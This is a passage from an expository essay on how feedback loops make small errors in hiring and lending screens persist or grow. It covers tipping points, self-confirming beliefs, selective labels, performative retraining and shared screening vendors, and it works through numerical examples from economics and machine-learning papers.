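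*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) adds data that don't respond to the model. If these make up a share α of each round's data, the upper limit on the share of an error that survives the round is multiplied by 1 − α. In the screening loop, this means that if a third of a group would make the same choice about training under any rule, the gain would drop from 0.9 to 0.6, and the 2-point fault would end as a gap of 5 points instead of 20. People who respond late, such as older workers who trained under an earlier rule, slow the gap's growth but don't reduce its final size.

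### Tipping points

In the three-result example the employer's rule jumps at 50%, so the gain is zero almost everywhere and unlimited at one point.

Suppose the group is at the better equilibrium, with 52% trained, and the employer underestimates the group's training rate by 2 points. The estimate is 50%, so the employer still hires the unclear cases, and 52% of the next cohort trains. The rate stays at 52% even if the error is permanent. If the employer underestimates the rate by 3 points, the estimate is 49%, so the employer rejects the unclear cases, and only 26% of the next cohort trains.

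Suppose someone then finds the error and removes it. The employer's estimate for the group is now an accurate 26%, but it keeps rejecting the unclear cases because the rule changes only when the estimate returns to 50%. A 3-point underestimate moved the group down, and it would take a 24-point overestimate to move it back. The overestimate would have to last only one round, because once 52% had trained, accurate estimates would keep the group there.

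The tipping point, here 50%, is the estimate below which a group moves to a worse equilibrium. Measuring the gain at 52% does not reveal it. An analyst who lowered the estimate from 52% to 51% would see no change in how people responded, and might conclude that the system was safe.

A group this close to the tipping point can fall into the worse equilibrium without any bias. Suppose the employer learns each round whether 100 randomly chosen members of the group are qualified. If the true rate is 52%, 2 points above the tipping point, chance alone will produce a count below 50 about three times in ten. With 2,500 people the risk is about 2% per round, or nearly 50% over 30 rounds. Chance is very unlikely to reverse the fall, because the true rate in the worse equilibrium is 26%, about 24 points below the tipping point. At that rate, a sample of 100 contains 50 or more qualified people less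 than once in a million rounds.

Optimism among workers can fail to end a bias that accurate data also leaves in place. If everyone in the group believed that employers were about to relax their rule, more of them would train, which would give employers a reason to relax it. But in the model in *Collective Reputation and the Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination* (Kim and Loury, 2018), the group's average may change too slowly for this to work. Employers use the same kind of three-result test, but workers retire at random and are replaced by newcomers, whom employers can't tell from the rest. Each newcomer decides once whether to train, based on what she expects over her whole career. If the average will take many years to reach the level at which employers change their rule, she will spend most of her career under the old rule, and training will pay her little more than it paid earlier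 workers.

In the worked example, the better job is now worth 0.65 over a career. Someone who starts t years before the change can expect a return of 0.26 + 0.26e^(−(q + r)t), where q is the rate at which workers retire and r is the rate at which they discount the future. Only people who start shortly before the change have much more reason to train. The trained share of everyone at work on the day of the change is at most 0.26 + 0.26q/(2q + r), which cannot exceed 39%. The group therefore never reaches 50%, however hopeful its members are. Kim and Loury call this a reputation trap. A group that starts outside the trap may recover or decline, depending on what its members expect.

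Baek and Makhdoumi, in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, find a similar threshold in a model where a firm gets worse at judging applicants from groups it has not recently hired from. If two identical groups start just on either side of the threshold, the firm ends up hiring steadily from the one above it and not at all from the one below. A mild intervention that stops short of the threshold therefore has no lasting effect, even if it runs for decades, while a drastic one that crosses it can work even if it is brief. Likewise, in the worked example, raising the estimate from 26% to 49% for twenty rounds changes nothing, but raising it to 50% for one round is enough.

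### Lax standards and negative feedback

The gain can also be negative. If a standard is so lax that a borderline signal suggests a person is unqualified, a stricter standard increases the return to investing in training. A low estimate then leads to a stricter standard, which leads more people to train and raises the true rate.

The employer's decision rule shows when this happens. At the standard, the group's odds of being qualified multiplied by the evidence from the signal equal the loss from a bad hire divided by the gain from a good one. If the group's odds alone are higher than that ratio, the signal at the standard must count against the applicant, so the standard is lax. If the signal is continuous and the loss from a bad hire is three times the gain from a good one, feedback turns negative once the employer believes that more than 75% of the group is qualified. If the loss and the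 gain are equal, it turns negative above 50%. The same small understatement can therefore discourage a group that employers already doubt and encourage one that they think well of.

Under the same formulas, a gain of −0.5 eventually turns a permanent understatement of 2 points into an estimated gap of 1.33 points, because the group's true rate rises by 0.67. The bias partly corrects itself, but never completely, and the burden of correcting it falls on the group. Its members face a stricter standard than equally qualified people in other groups, and some spend money on training they would not otherwise have needed.

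A one-off error fades too, but in swings. The true rate goes 1 point above the equilibrium, then half a point below it, then a quarter of a point above. If the gain is below −1, the swings grow, and the system can end up in a permanent cycle. Liu and colleagues found such a cycle in a simulation based on American credit scores. Lowering the cost of becoming creditworthy for Black borrowers raised their qualification rate up to a point, but when the cost was very low, the rate began to cycle and its average fell. This probably happened because the low cost led most of the group to qualify, the lender then relaxed its standard, and people had little reason to invest in becoming creditworthy.

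Some writers use "negative feedback" for any loop with bad results, which makes the term confusing. Pagan and colleagues criticize this usage and also warn against equating negative feedback with stability. A loop with a gain of −1.5 is unstable even though its feedback is negative, and positive feedback can be stable, as it is with a gain of 0.5.

### Do small biases compound?

The arithmetic supports a narrower claim than the one Pagan and colleagues report in many papers on algorithmic fairness, that feedback perpetuates or reinforces bias. A small error compounds like debt only if the gain is at least 1. Below that, only a permanent error grows, and it grows to a limit. Turning 2 points into 20 takes a gain of 0.9, which means that when the estimate falls by ten points, nine people in every hundred change their minds about training. With a lower gain, the group has to be near a tipping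 point, where the size of the error matters less than whether it takes the group past that point.

Several assumptions in Coate and Loury's model make such a strong response easier to get. Everyone in the group learns what standard to expect and reacts before the next estimate. All employers share one estimate. No applicant has a track record, so employers must rely on the group's reputation and one signal. The model doesn't specify how many people are near the margin, which can decide the result. In their credit-score simulations, Liu and colleagues compared a common rule for all groups with separate rules for each. The choice changed the groups' final qualification rates by less than 3 points with evenly spread costs of investing. With costs bunched around two values, the difference could be large and depended on where the group had started.

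Experiments on retraining alone, with no people responding, also give mixed results. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models a trait such as misanthropy or superstitious optimism, trained the original model on the altered model's outputs, and repeated this for several rounds. They counted a trait as amplified if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In the experiments with free-form documents, this happened in 12 of 270 trials. In one chat experiment, the trait grew when they started with 24 examples of it but faded when they started with 26.

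Traits grew reliably when Roe and colleagues trained models to prefer their own recent outputs to the original model's, and started each round from the previous round's model. The growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the original model each time. Restarting discards the accumulated drift, so this result fits the idea that an error must persist between rounds to grow.

A decision rule can also add new bias each round. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photos of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, with nothing in the photos to show which are which. A model that always picks the likelier label will call them all nurses. A model that picks labels at random in the proportions it learned will keep the share of nurses at two thirds. In their experiments, gender bias grew considerably in a model that labelled what people in pictures were doing,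 while a simpler image classifier stayed stable.

The clearest field evidence of a bias that fades comes from BlaBlaCar, a French service on which drivers sell seats on long car journeys. Lambin and Palikot (2026) found in *Fighting discrimination with reputation* that new drivers from ethnic minorities earned 11.6% less than comparable drivers. After about twenty reviews, the gap was small and no longer statistically significant. Lambin and Palikot estimate that passengers expected a quality of 3.06 out of 5 from a new minority driver, but gave an average rating of 4.92 after the ride.

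Lambin and Palikot estimate that minority newcomers, despite facing low expectations, put in more effort than other newcomers and cut their prices further, because each review did more to change passengers' minds. Their setting differs from Coate and Loury's model because each driver builds her own reputation and the evidence covers only people who had already joined the platform. In a simulation where reviews never changed passengers' belief about the group, minority newcomers' effort fell by 5.4%, and their shortfall in expected profit widened from €32.7 to €49.1. In another simulation with more informative ratings, their effort rose by 79% and the shortfall narrowed to €26.0.

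## Self-confirming discrimination: errors that survive because rejected people are not observed

Passengers on BlaBlaCar could discover that they had underrated minority drivers because many passengers rode with them anyway. But an employer that rejects applicants never finds out how well they would have done the job, so it can hold a false belief about them indefinitely.

Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as a state in which each player does what is best given her beliefs, and her beliefs are correct about everything that happens while everyone behaves this way. She may be wrong about what would happen if she acted differently, because she never sees it. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) credits Battigalli with independently introducing the idea in 1987 as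 "conjectural equilibrium". It also proves, for a more general version, that more informative feedback narrows the range of behaviour such an equilibrium can sustain. Coate and Loury's employers meet a stricter standard, since their estimate is also right about the people they reject.

### What would happen if the employer hired the people it rejects

Suppose, in the three-result example, that 52% of a group is trained regardless of what the employer does, but the employer believes that only 26% is, so it rejects applicants with unclear results. It hires only people who pass the test, and everyone who passes is qualified, so its hires give it no reason to change its belief.

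A careful employer might still notice that too many people pass. If 26% of the group were trained, 10.4% of applicants would pass, but 20.8% do. The employer can explain this away by assuming that the test is easier for this group. It might think that 80% of the group's qualified members pass, when only 40% do, and that about 48% of the unqualified get an unclear result, when only 20% do. It would then expect exactly the results it sees, with 20.8% passing, 40.8% getting an unclear result and 38.4% failing. On these assumptions, only 13% of applicants with unclear results are qualified, whereas the true figure is 76%.

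To tell this error from a self-fulfilling belief, we can ask what would happen if the employer started hiring the unclear cases tomorrow.

| | Self-confirming: employer believes 26%, truth is 52% | Self-fulfilling: employer believes 26%, truth is 26% |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear cases who are qualified | 76% | 51% |
| Profit per applicant if the employer rejects them | 0.208 | 0.104 |
| Profit per applicant if it hires them | 0.232 | −0.184 |
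| Share of the next cohort that trains, once people know of the change | 52% | 52% |

If the belief is self-confirming, the first few hires show that it is wrong. If it is self-fulfilling, new hires will perform as the employer expected until a cohort has heard about the change in hiring and had time to train, so an employer that ran a short trial and lost money on it would conclude that it had been right about the group.

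### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers use the term "selective labels" for data in which past decisions determine whose outcomes anyone records. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, illustrate it with bail: a court learns whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. When a firm retrains a model on its own decisions, the loop has these steps, adapted from Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*:

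1. The firm puts a model into use.
2. People apply, and may have changed their behaviour because of the model.
3. The firm sees every applicant's characteristics, and the model turns them into a score.
4. The firm accepts everyone whose score reaches the cut-off.
5. It learns the outcomes of the people it accepted, retrains the model on them, and starts again.

Suppose a firm uses the three-result test, and a model estimates what share of a group's unclear cases are qualified. The firm hires these people if the estimate is at least 75%, because a bad hire costs three times what a good one earns. The true share is 76%, so hiring them is profitable on average. The model starts with the records of ten such people from a pilot scheme. If seven of them were qualified, the estimate is 70% and the firm rejects every later unclear case. It then gets no new records, so retraining the model gives 70%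 every time. Chance alone will produce seven or fewer qualified people out of ten about 44% of the time.

After a lucky start in which eight of the ten were qualified, the firm keeps hiring and updating its estimate, but hiring stops for good if the estimate ever drops below 75%. For a firm that retrains after every hire, the chance of this eventually happening is 87%. The risk is so high because the true share is only just above the cut-off, which also means that the mistake does the firm little harm. But people with unclear results, about 41% of the group, lose any chance of the job.

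Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo give a starker example, in which nobody changes their behaviour. Every applicant would repay a loan. Nine in ten have a trait scored −1, and one in ten has it scored +1. The model multiplies the trait by a single weight, which cannot be negative, and the lender accepts anyone whose result is zero or more. With data on everybody, the best weight is zero, and the lender accepts everybody. If the model starts with any positive weight, the lender accepts only the people scored +1. They all repay, so retraining on their data pushes the weight up to the highest value allowed. The lender then rejects nine in ten applicants, all of whom would have repaid, and sees only repaid loans from the rest. Real models have more than one weight, so the example shows how bad the problem can get but not how common it is.

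Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, prove a more general result about fixed cut-offs. If a firm's current rule rejects a type of applicant it would profit from accepting, a model that keeps rejecting them can do as well on the firm's data as any other model. Collecting more data under the same rule doesn't help. In the paper's plainest example, a lender's first policy rejects a whole racial group. The lender then has no repayment data on that group, so any later model's predictions for its members are guesses.

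The same data can make a screener look fairer than it is. A common test of fairness compares the groups' true positive rates. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) that a firm that calculates these rates only from people it accepted will always find 100% in both groups. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests of credit models on approved borrowers misstate both accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

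### Many employers, shared records

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) studies a market in which firms can learn from each other, so one firm's bad luck might not matter. N firms hire one worker each, in turn. Each firm sees the candidates' characteristics and the full record of earlier firms' hires. It uses that record to estimate how characteristics relate to skill, separately for each group, and hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill. No firm is prejudiced, and the two groups are identical.

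At the start, each firm has to hire from a group fixed in advance, which gives the market some data on both groups. If the minority workers in this small sample happen to do badly, firms will underestimate the minority group. Komiyama and Noda call the underestimation perpetual if no firm hires from that group again. They measure the damage by regret, which is the difference in expected skill between the best candidate and the one the firm chose, summed over all hires.

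If every firm sees one candidate from each group, the market corrects itself. Eventually a firm meets a majority candidate so weak that even an underrated minority candidate looks better, and hiring the minority candidate adds to the data on that group. Regret, the total loss over N hires, then grows no faster than roughly the square root of N. A hundredfold increase in hires raises this limit only about tenfold, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero.

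This changes if each firm sees one minority candidate and more than log₂ N majority candidates. The best of many majority candidates is hardly ever weak, so the underrated minority candidate never ranks first. Komiyama and Noda prove, for a model with a single characteristic, that perpetual underestimation then has a substantial probability and that regret grows roughly in proportion to N. They call the required imbalance small, but with a million hires it means at least 20 majority candidates for every minority candidate, so the minority makes up less than 5% of applicants. The theorem doesn't cover ratios between that one and an even split.

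Each firm in this model hires only once, so a firm that tried out a minority candidate would bear the whole cost while later firms got most of the benefit. Komiyama and Noda add that the harm would be greater if workers could choose whether to train. An underrated group would have less reason to train, so the false belief about its skills would start to become true.

### Learning from failures and learning from successes

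A tiny initial difference can matter even when the employer judges people individually, depending on the kind of news it gets about them. In *Early-Career Discrimination*, Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2023) consider an employer with one job and two workers, A and B, from different groups. Each worker is either good or bad at the job, and the employer can find out which only by giving them the work. If it thinks A has a 51% chance of being good and B has a 49% chance, it tries A first.

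In some jobs, such as high-stakes sales, employers learn about workers mainly from their successes. Suppose a good worker has a big success about once a year and a bad worker never does. If A has no success, the employer's estimate of the probability that A is good falls from 51% to 49% in about four weeks. From then on the employer divides the work equally, so A's advantage is a head start of about four weeks. A smaller initial difference would make the head start shorter.

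In other jobs, such as flying airliners or routine surgery, employers learn about workers mostly from their failures. Suppose a bad worker has a serious failure about once a year and a good worker never does. Each week without a failure raises the employer's opinion of A. B gets a chance only if A turns out to be bad, which has a 49% probability, and even then B waits a year on average. With future earnings discounted at 10% a year, B's expected lifetime earnings are 43% of A's.

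Making the two workers more alike barely helps B. As the initial difference shrinks to nothing, the ratio of B's expected earnings to A's approaches

(1 − p) × λ / (λ + r)

where p is the chance that A is good, λ is the rate at which a bad worker fails, and r is the discount rate. With the numbers above, this is 45%. Even if the employer could spot a bad worker instantly, it would be only 49%, because B never gets a turn if A is good. The employer need not have a false belief about B. It just never tests the one it has.

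Bardhi and colleagues show that the contrast between the two kinds of job holds when the initial difference exists only in the employer's beliefs, and that it becomes sharper when workers can invest in their skills beforehand. The contrast requires scarce jobs, since an employer with room for both workers would learn about both, and groups that are nearly equal at the start. In one example, where A has a two-thirds chance of being good and B has a one-third chance, the earnings gap is slightly larger when the employer learns from successes.

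### Employers who stop after bad luck

*Endogenous Learning and the Persistence of Employer Biases in the Labor Market* (Lepage, 2020) models employers who know how productive their own group is but are unsure about another group, and who learn about it only from the people they hire. Their initial guess is right on average. In the paper's simulations, an employer's first hire from the unfamiliar group moves the employer's estimate a third of the way towards that person's productivity, so one bad hire can make the employer much too pessimistic about the group.

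An employer whose first hire from the group is good will overrate the group, hire more of its members and find out that they are ordinary. If the first few hires are bad, the employer may stop hiring from the group, and then its low opinion never changes. These employers know that hiring from the group is informative and will accept some loss of profit to learn more, but the worse the group looks, the less they expect to gain from another try.

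Errors in the group's favour therefore disappear, while errors against it accumulate. In the long run, the group's members all work for employers that judge them accurately, and all other employers underrate them. If the group makes up a quarter of the workforce, as in the simulations, three quarters of employers underrate it. The group's wage ends up below what its members produce, even though both groups are equally productive. Unlike in Coate and Loury's model, this can happen even if the group's members train as much as others. *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) also reports an experimental labour market whose results support the model's main predictions.

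The best field evidence comes from *Learning to Discriminate on the Job* (Benson and Lepage, 2025), which followed more than 27,000 managers at a large American retailer between 2009 and 2016. The study measured a hire's success by how long the worker stayed and why they left. Black and white workers stayed for similar lengths of time on average, but managers who had bad luck with Black workers, especially early on, went on to hire fewer of them. The study estimates that managers' first experiences alone reduced later hiring of Black workers by 7.3%, or about 1,000 people a year.

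Benson and Lepage also tested whether prejudiced managers might drive Black workers away and then avoid hiring more. Such managers should have been slow to hire their first Black worker, and their bad experiences should have come in runs, but neither pattern appeared. After one bad experience, a manager's next Black hires were less likely to turn out badly, which suggests that the manager had become more selective.

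### Choosing whom to look at closely

Screeners also decide how much evidence to gather about each person. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) models an employer that must promote either Michael or Wendy and prefers to spend less attention assessing them. A worker who makes an effort has an 80% chance of being productive, and one who doesn't has a 60% chance. If the employer expects only Michael to make an effort, it can save attention by promoting him unless Wendy is clearly better. In a numerical example, Michael gets the promotion 98% of the time when he is more productive, 74% of the time when they are equally productive, and 9% of the time when Wendy is more productive.

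Wendy now has less reason to make an effort. Effort would raise her chance of promotion by about 6.4 percentage points, compared with nearly 10 for Michael. (Echenique and Li report 8.1 points for Wendy, but their own formula gives 6.4.) If each of them needs a gain of at least 7 points to make the effort worthwhile, he will make it and she won't. The employer was therefore right to expect less of her and, from its own point of view, to look at her work less closely.

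This is self-fulfilling discrimination, because the employer's beliefs are correct. Phelps and many later economists assumed that employers have worse information about some groups, but here the employer chooses to be poorly informed. The unequal equilibrium exists only when assessing workers closely is moderately difficult. If it is easy, the employer assesses both workers well enough to make effort worthwhile for both, and if it is very difficult, neither has much reason to try. An equilibrium with equal treatment always exists too, but the employer sometimes earns more from the unequal one, so the pursuit of profit may not end the discrimination.

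### Would competition or experiments expose the error?

Aigner and Cain argue that mistaken employers lose out to better-informed rivals. Their argument is stronger against self-confirming beliefs than against self-fulfilling ones. In the worked example, a rival that hires the unclear cases from the underrated group makes 0.232 per applicant instead of 0.208, without waiting for anyone to change their behaviour.

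But the rival first has to suspect an error. An employer that thinks only 13% of the unclear cases are qualified will expect to lose, on each trial hire, about 2.5 times what it gains from a good hire. Lepage also notes that if employers can see how their competitors' hires turn out, each has less reason to pay for its own experiments.

Lepage tested the argument from competition by simulating a market in which 2% of employers leave each period and new ones replace them. A wage gap lasted even when biased employers were 25% more likely to leave and all newcomers started without bias, because some newcomers had bad luck of their own. The gap was larger when newcomers adopted the average opinion of existing employers, even though biased employers were then twice as likely to leave. If turnover is high enough, though, there are always enough new employers to hire the whole group at a fair wage,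 and the gap disappears. Competition therefore seems likely to reduce this kind of discrimination by an amount that depends on how quickly new employers arrive and whom they learn from.

Workers could also accept low pay for a chance to prove themselves. Bardhi and colleagues allow for this, and even let workers pay the employer. Workers from both groups then bid for the same scarce jobs, and the slightly disfavoured group waits just as long as it would without bidding.

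A large employer can find the error more easily because it hires enough people for good and bad luck to average out. The retailer that Benson and Lepage studied was large enough, but its managers seemed to learn from their own hires and not from those of other managers in the same store. Benson and Lepage suggest that a hiring algorithm could pool the experience of many managers. That would protect applicants from one manager's bad luck, but if the pooled model rejected a group everywhere, the firm would get no new evidence about that group from any store.

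An experiment can also come too late. Suppose the employer in the worked example estimated the group's qualification rate at 26% when it was 52%, and the true rate has since fallen to 40% because people have begun to respond to the strict rule by training less. If the employer now hires the unclear cases as a trial, two thirds of them will turn out to be qualified, which is far more than it expected but less than the 75% it needs to break even. It will lose money and go back to rejecting them, and the share of the group that trains will keep falling towards 26%.

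## What changes when the screener is a retrained algorithm used by many firms

In most of these models, employers judge people on one signal and can set a separate standard for each group. Commercial screening software usually combines many characteristics into one score, often without using race or sex, and its developer retrains it as new data come in. One vendor may also serve dozens of competing employers.

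### One rule for groups that show their skills differently

Equally qualified people from different groups can look different on paper. For example, Liu and colleagues mention that letters of recommendation tend to describe competent men and women in different terms, so a rule that judges one group's letters accurately may be less accurate for the other's. Liu and colleagues extend Coate and Loury's model to this situation. In each round, the firm applies a single rule to all applicants, choosing the one that earns it the most overall given each group's current qualification rate. People see how often the rule accepts qualified and unqualified members of their own group, and decide whether to invest in becoming qualified. The firm then refits the rule to the new cohort.

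If one rule can separate qualified from unqualified people perfectly in every group, the firm will adopt it, and every group will reach the 65% that a perfect test produces in the worked example. The only other equilibrium is at zero.

The difficulty arises when the perfect rule differs between groups but the firm must use one rule for both. Suppose groups A and B are equally large and have the same training costs. A's perfect rule accepts 80% of B's qualified members and 20% of B's unqualified members, and B's perfect rule has the same error rates for A. A compromise between the two rules accepts 90% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in each group.

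| Rule | Share of A that trains | Share of B that trains |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect for A | 65% | 39% |
| Compromise | 52% | 52% |
| Perfect for B | 39% | 65% |

Liu and colleagues analyse a case like this in which the firm can change the weight it gives to each characteristic but can't move the cut-off. If a good hire earns more than a bad one costs, the compromise is an unstable equilibrium and the two lopsided outcomes are stable. The firm then mainly wants to avoid missing qualified people, so it fits the rule to the group that has more of them. If 52.1% of A and 51.9% of B happen to train, the firm switches to A's rule. In the next round, 65% of A and 39% of B train, which makes A's rule the better choice again. The firm also earns slightly more than under the compromise, so it has no reason to go back.

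In this example, the two groups are equally able and the rule never uses group membership, yet it gives them different incentives to train. In Coate and Loury's model, a rule that ignored group membership would give both groups the same incentive, because signals mean the same thing for both.

If a bad hire costs more than a good one earns, as in the worked example, the firm mainly wants to keep unqualified people out, so it fits the rule to the group that has more of them. That group responds by training, the other group falls behind, and the firm switches rules. No equilibrium is stable, and with these numbers the groups swap places every round, at 65% and 39%. Someone who examined a single round would find one group far ahead, but which group was ahead would depend on the round.

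Unequal training costs can rule out one of the lopsided outcomes. Suppose a good hire again earns more than a bad one costs, but training is twice as expensive for A, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 2. Even under the rule that suits A perfectly, only 32.5% of A would train, compared with 39% of B. The firm therefore always ends up with the rule that suits B, and only 19.5% of A trains.

A single test score can create the same conflict if qualified members of one group tend to score lower than qualified members of the other. A cut-off low enough for the lower-scoring group lets in some unqualified members of the higher-scoring group, so people in that group have less reason to train. A cut-off that suits the higher-scoring group turns away some qualified members of the lower-scoring group.

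Real data rarely allow a perfect rule even within one group. For their simulations, Liu and colleagues used a Federal Reserve report's summary of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. For each racial group, it shows the distribution of scores among people who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt and among those who didn't. The two distributions overlap considerably. Liu and colleagues treated the ability to repay as something people acquire by investing, for instance by working at a stable job or taking job-preparation classes. They assumed that everyone who had invested would repay and everyone else would default.

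The data can't test that assumption. They show how scores differ between people who repaid and people who didn't, but not how one person's score would change if she invested. Liu and colleagues also had to choose the investment costs themselves. They call the exercise stylized and only an illustration, and they warn against reading it as policy advice. They add that a good business owner may default because of an economic shock that she couldn't have prevented by investing. The cycle they found for Black borrowers therefore shows what the model can produce with realistic scores, but it is weak evidence about American lending.

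Their firm also knows its error rates among everyone, including the people it rejects. Baek and Makhdoumi ran a simulation without this advantage, in which a firm fits a linear model of skill to its past hires and uses it to choose the next ones. As in their theoretical model, hiring from a group settled either at zero or at a steady positive rate. The firm must start out more accurate about a smaller group to keep hiring from it, because the same hiring rate gives the firm fewer people to learn from.

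### When retraining settles

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction "performative" if it affects the outcome it predicts, as when a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate that pushes the borrower into default. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped produce gives the same model. Such a model fits the population it has shaped as well as any model of its type could.

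*Performative Prediction* illustrates this with a biased coin, which we can adapt to loans. Suppose two types of borrower would repay 60% and 40% of the time if the bank's forecasts had no effect. For each point a forecast is above or below 50%, the true rate shifts 0.2 points from that baseline in the same direction, because borrowers with better forecasts get cheaper loans. The bank starts by forecasting 60% and 40%, and the true rates become 62% and 38%. It retrains on these, and the true rates move to 62.4% and 37.6%. The forecasts settle at 62.5% and 37.5%, where they match the true rates. The gap has grown from 20 points to 25, which is 20 / (1 − 0.2), the same formula as for a permanent error with a feedback gain of 0.2.

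The bank could achieve a lower average squared error than this stable model does. The error is lowest when the bank forecasts 66.7% and 33.3%. The true rates are then 63.3% and 36.7%, so the forecasts are wrong about both types. But they widen the gap between the two types' true rates, and individual outcomes are easier to predict when the odds are further from even. A bank that understood the feedback and cared only about prediction error would therefore treat the weaker borrowers worse than a bank that kept retraining.

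*Performative Prediction* also gives an exact condition for convergence. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two possible starting models by at most

s × L / c

where s is how strongly the data respond to the model, L is how quickly the slope of the loss function can change, and c is the least that the loss function curves. If this number is below 1, retraining leads to the same stable model from any start. Without these conditions it can fail. Suppose the outcome is always 1 when the model predicts less than a half, and always 0 otherwise. A model that starts by predicting 0 will then alternate between 1 and 0 forever. If the loss function is a straight line, even a very weak response can make a model swing between its extremes.

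The condition doesn't cover the three-result example, because the employer's rule jumps at 50%. Retraining still converges in that example, to either 52% or 26% depending on where it starts. The model is accurate at both values, so you can't tell from its convergence or accuracy that one value is worse for everybody. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2024) reports a similar problem in wage bargaining, where learning algorithms can settle on an unequal split between equally deserving parties.

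*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more hopeful result. Hardt assumes that the average outcome is the sum of two parts: a "stable signal" that the model can't affect, such as the quality of a video, and the model's own prediction multiplied by a feedback strength. If that strength is positive but below 1, retraining settles at the stable signal divided by one minus the feedback strength. Above 1, predictions would grow without limit, but a large enough penalty on big predictions (a standard technique called regularization) prevents this. In both cases, the influence of the starting model fades and the final model ranks items by the stable signal. In Hardt's example, clicks on a platform depend 90% on how prominently it displays an item and only 10% on quality, yet suitably regularized retraining would still end up ranking items by quality.

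This could apply to a screening model that starts out biased, but three of Hardt's assumptions are doubtful there. First, feedback must be proportional to the prediction, which rules out tipping points. Second, feedback must be equally strong for everyone to preserve the ranking. If two groups have the same stable signal of 10 points but feedback strengths of 0.5 and 0.8, their scores settle at 20 and 50, and Hardt notes that unequal feedback can cause this kind of distortion. Third, every type of person must stay in the data, but a firm that learns only about the people it hires loses data on the types it rejects.

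Hardt also shows how to estimate the feedback strength from three successive models. Without regularization, the strength is the second change divided by the first. If the models' estimate for a group goes from 40% to 36% and then to 34%, the strength is 2 / 4 = 0.5. A firm could calculate this from its own records. The calculated strength will be wrong if something else changed between the rounds, and it can't reveal a tipping point that the group hasn't reached.

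### One vendor, many employers

In Coate and Loury's model, each employer is too small to change a group's incentives, but a vendor that screens applicants for many employers may be large enough. At the better equilibrium, 52% of the group trains and every employer hires applicants with unclear results. If a fault in one vendor's model makes its clients reject these applicants, and those clients have a share s of all openings, the return to training falls to 0.52 − 0.26s. When s is more than about 8%, less than half of the group trains, which gives the other employers a reason to reject applicants with unclear results too. The share of the group that trains then falls to 26%.

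Repairing the damage takes a much larger vendor than causing it. If the group is at 26% and a vendor persuades its clients to hire the unclear cases, the clients profit from the change only if they have about 70% of all openings, the same share that a single large employer would need. They need more than 92% before other employers would follow out of self-interest. The 8% figure is so low because the group starts only 2 points above its tipping point, and it would be higher for a group that starts further above.

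*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on a real vendor. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average. Employers could use the scores as they liked, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, so an applicant without a recommendation probably had little chance of having a human read their application.

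Bommasani and colleagues found that the models rejected 10% of people who applied to four positions, and 4% of those who applied to ten, everywhere they applied. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants independently of the others, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The observed rates were also significantly higher than their more careful baseline, which used each position's own rejection rate.

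Part of the reason is that pymetrics reused each person's game results for applications within the next 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. At the average rejection rate, someone who applies to two employers with unrelated models has an 83% chance of being recommended at least once. If the employers share a model, the chance is 58%, because the second application gets the same result as the first.

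Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, but people don't apply for every kind of job. When the simulation limited applicants to positions connected to their real applications through shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, they would have needed 10.

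The excess may not all be due to the shared vendor. If some applicants are weaker candidates for most jobs, even employers with separate and accurate screening will tend to reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they couldn't separate this effect from arbitrary rejections repeated across employers. For comparison, they used an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms and found that rejections were close to independent. But its designers had deliberately made the applicants equally appealing, which removed much of the variation in quality that would make real rejections overlap.

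The study reports who got a recommendation, and it found that about one position in ten had an adverse impact on Black applicants under US guidelines. It doesn't show whether anyone trained more or less as a result, and most people in the data applied to only one position that used the system. It also doesn't measure how well the models identified good workers, which is needed to calculate the return to investing.

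Suppose that, in the worked example, every employer adds a games test before the usual three-result test, 58.2% of applicants pass it, and training has no effect on who passes. The true and false positive rates both fall to 58.2% of their former values, which lowers the return to investing from 0.52 to 0.30. Because less than half of the group now trains, employers stop hiring the unclear cases, and the share that trains ends up at 15%. This can happen without any bias against the group. If training improved people's game results, the games test could strengthen the incentive instead.

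A large vendor could also correct errors by pooling the results of many clients' hires and running trials that last long enough for people to respond. However, if the vendor trains its next model on people hired through the current one, the new model will partly learn to copy the old one.

### Human review

Firms and public agencies often respond to concerns about such systems by leaving the final decision to a person. This can weaken the loop only if the reviewer is willing to depart from the score.

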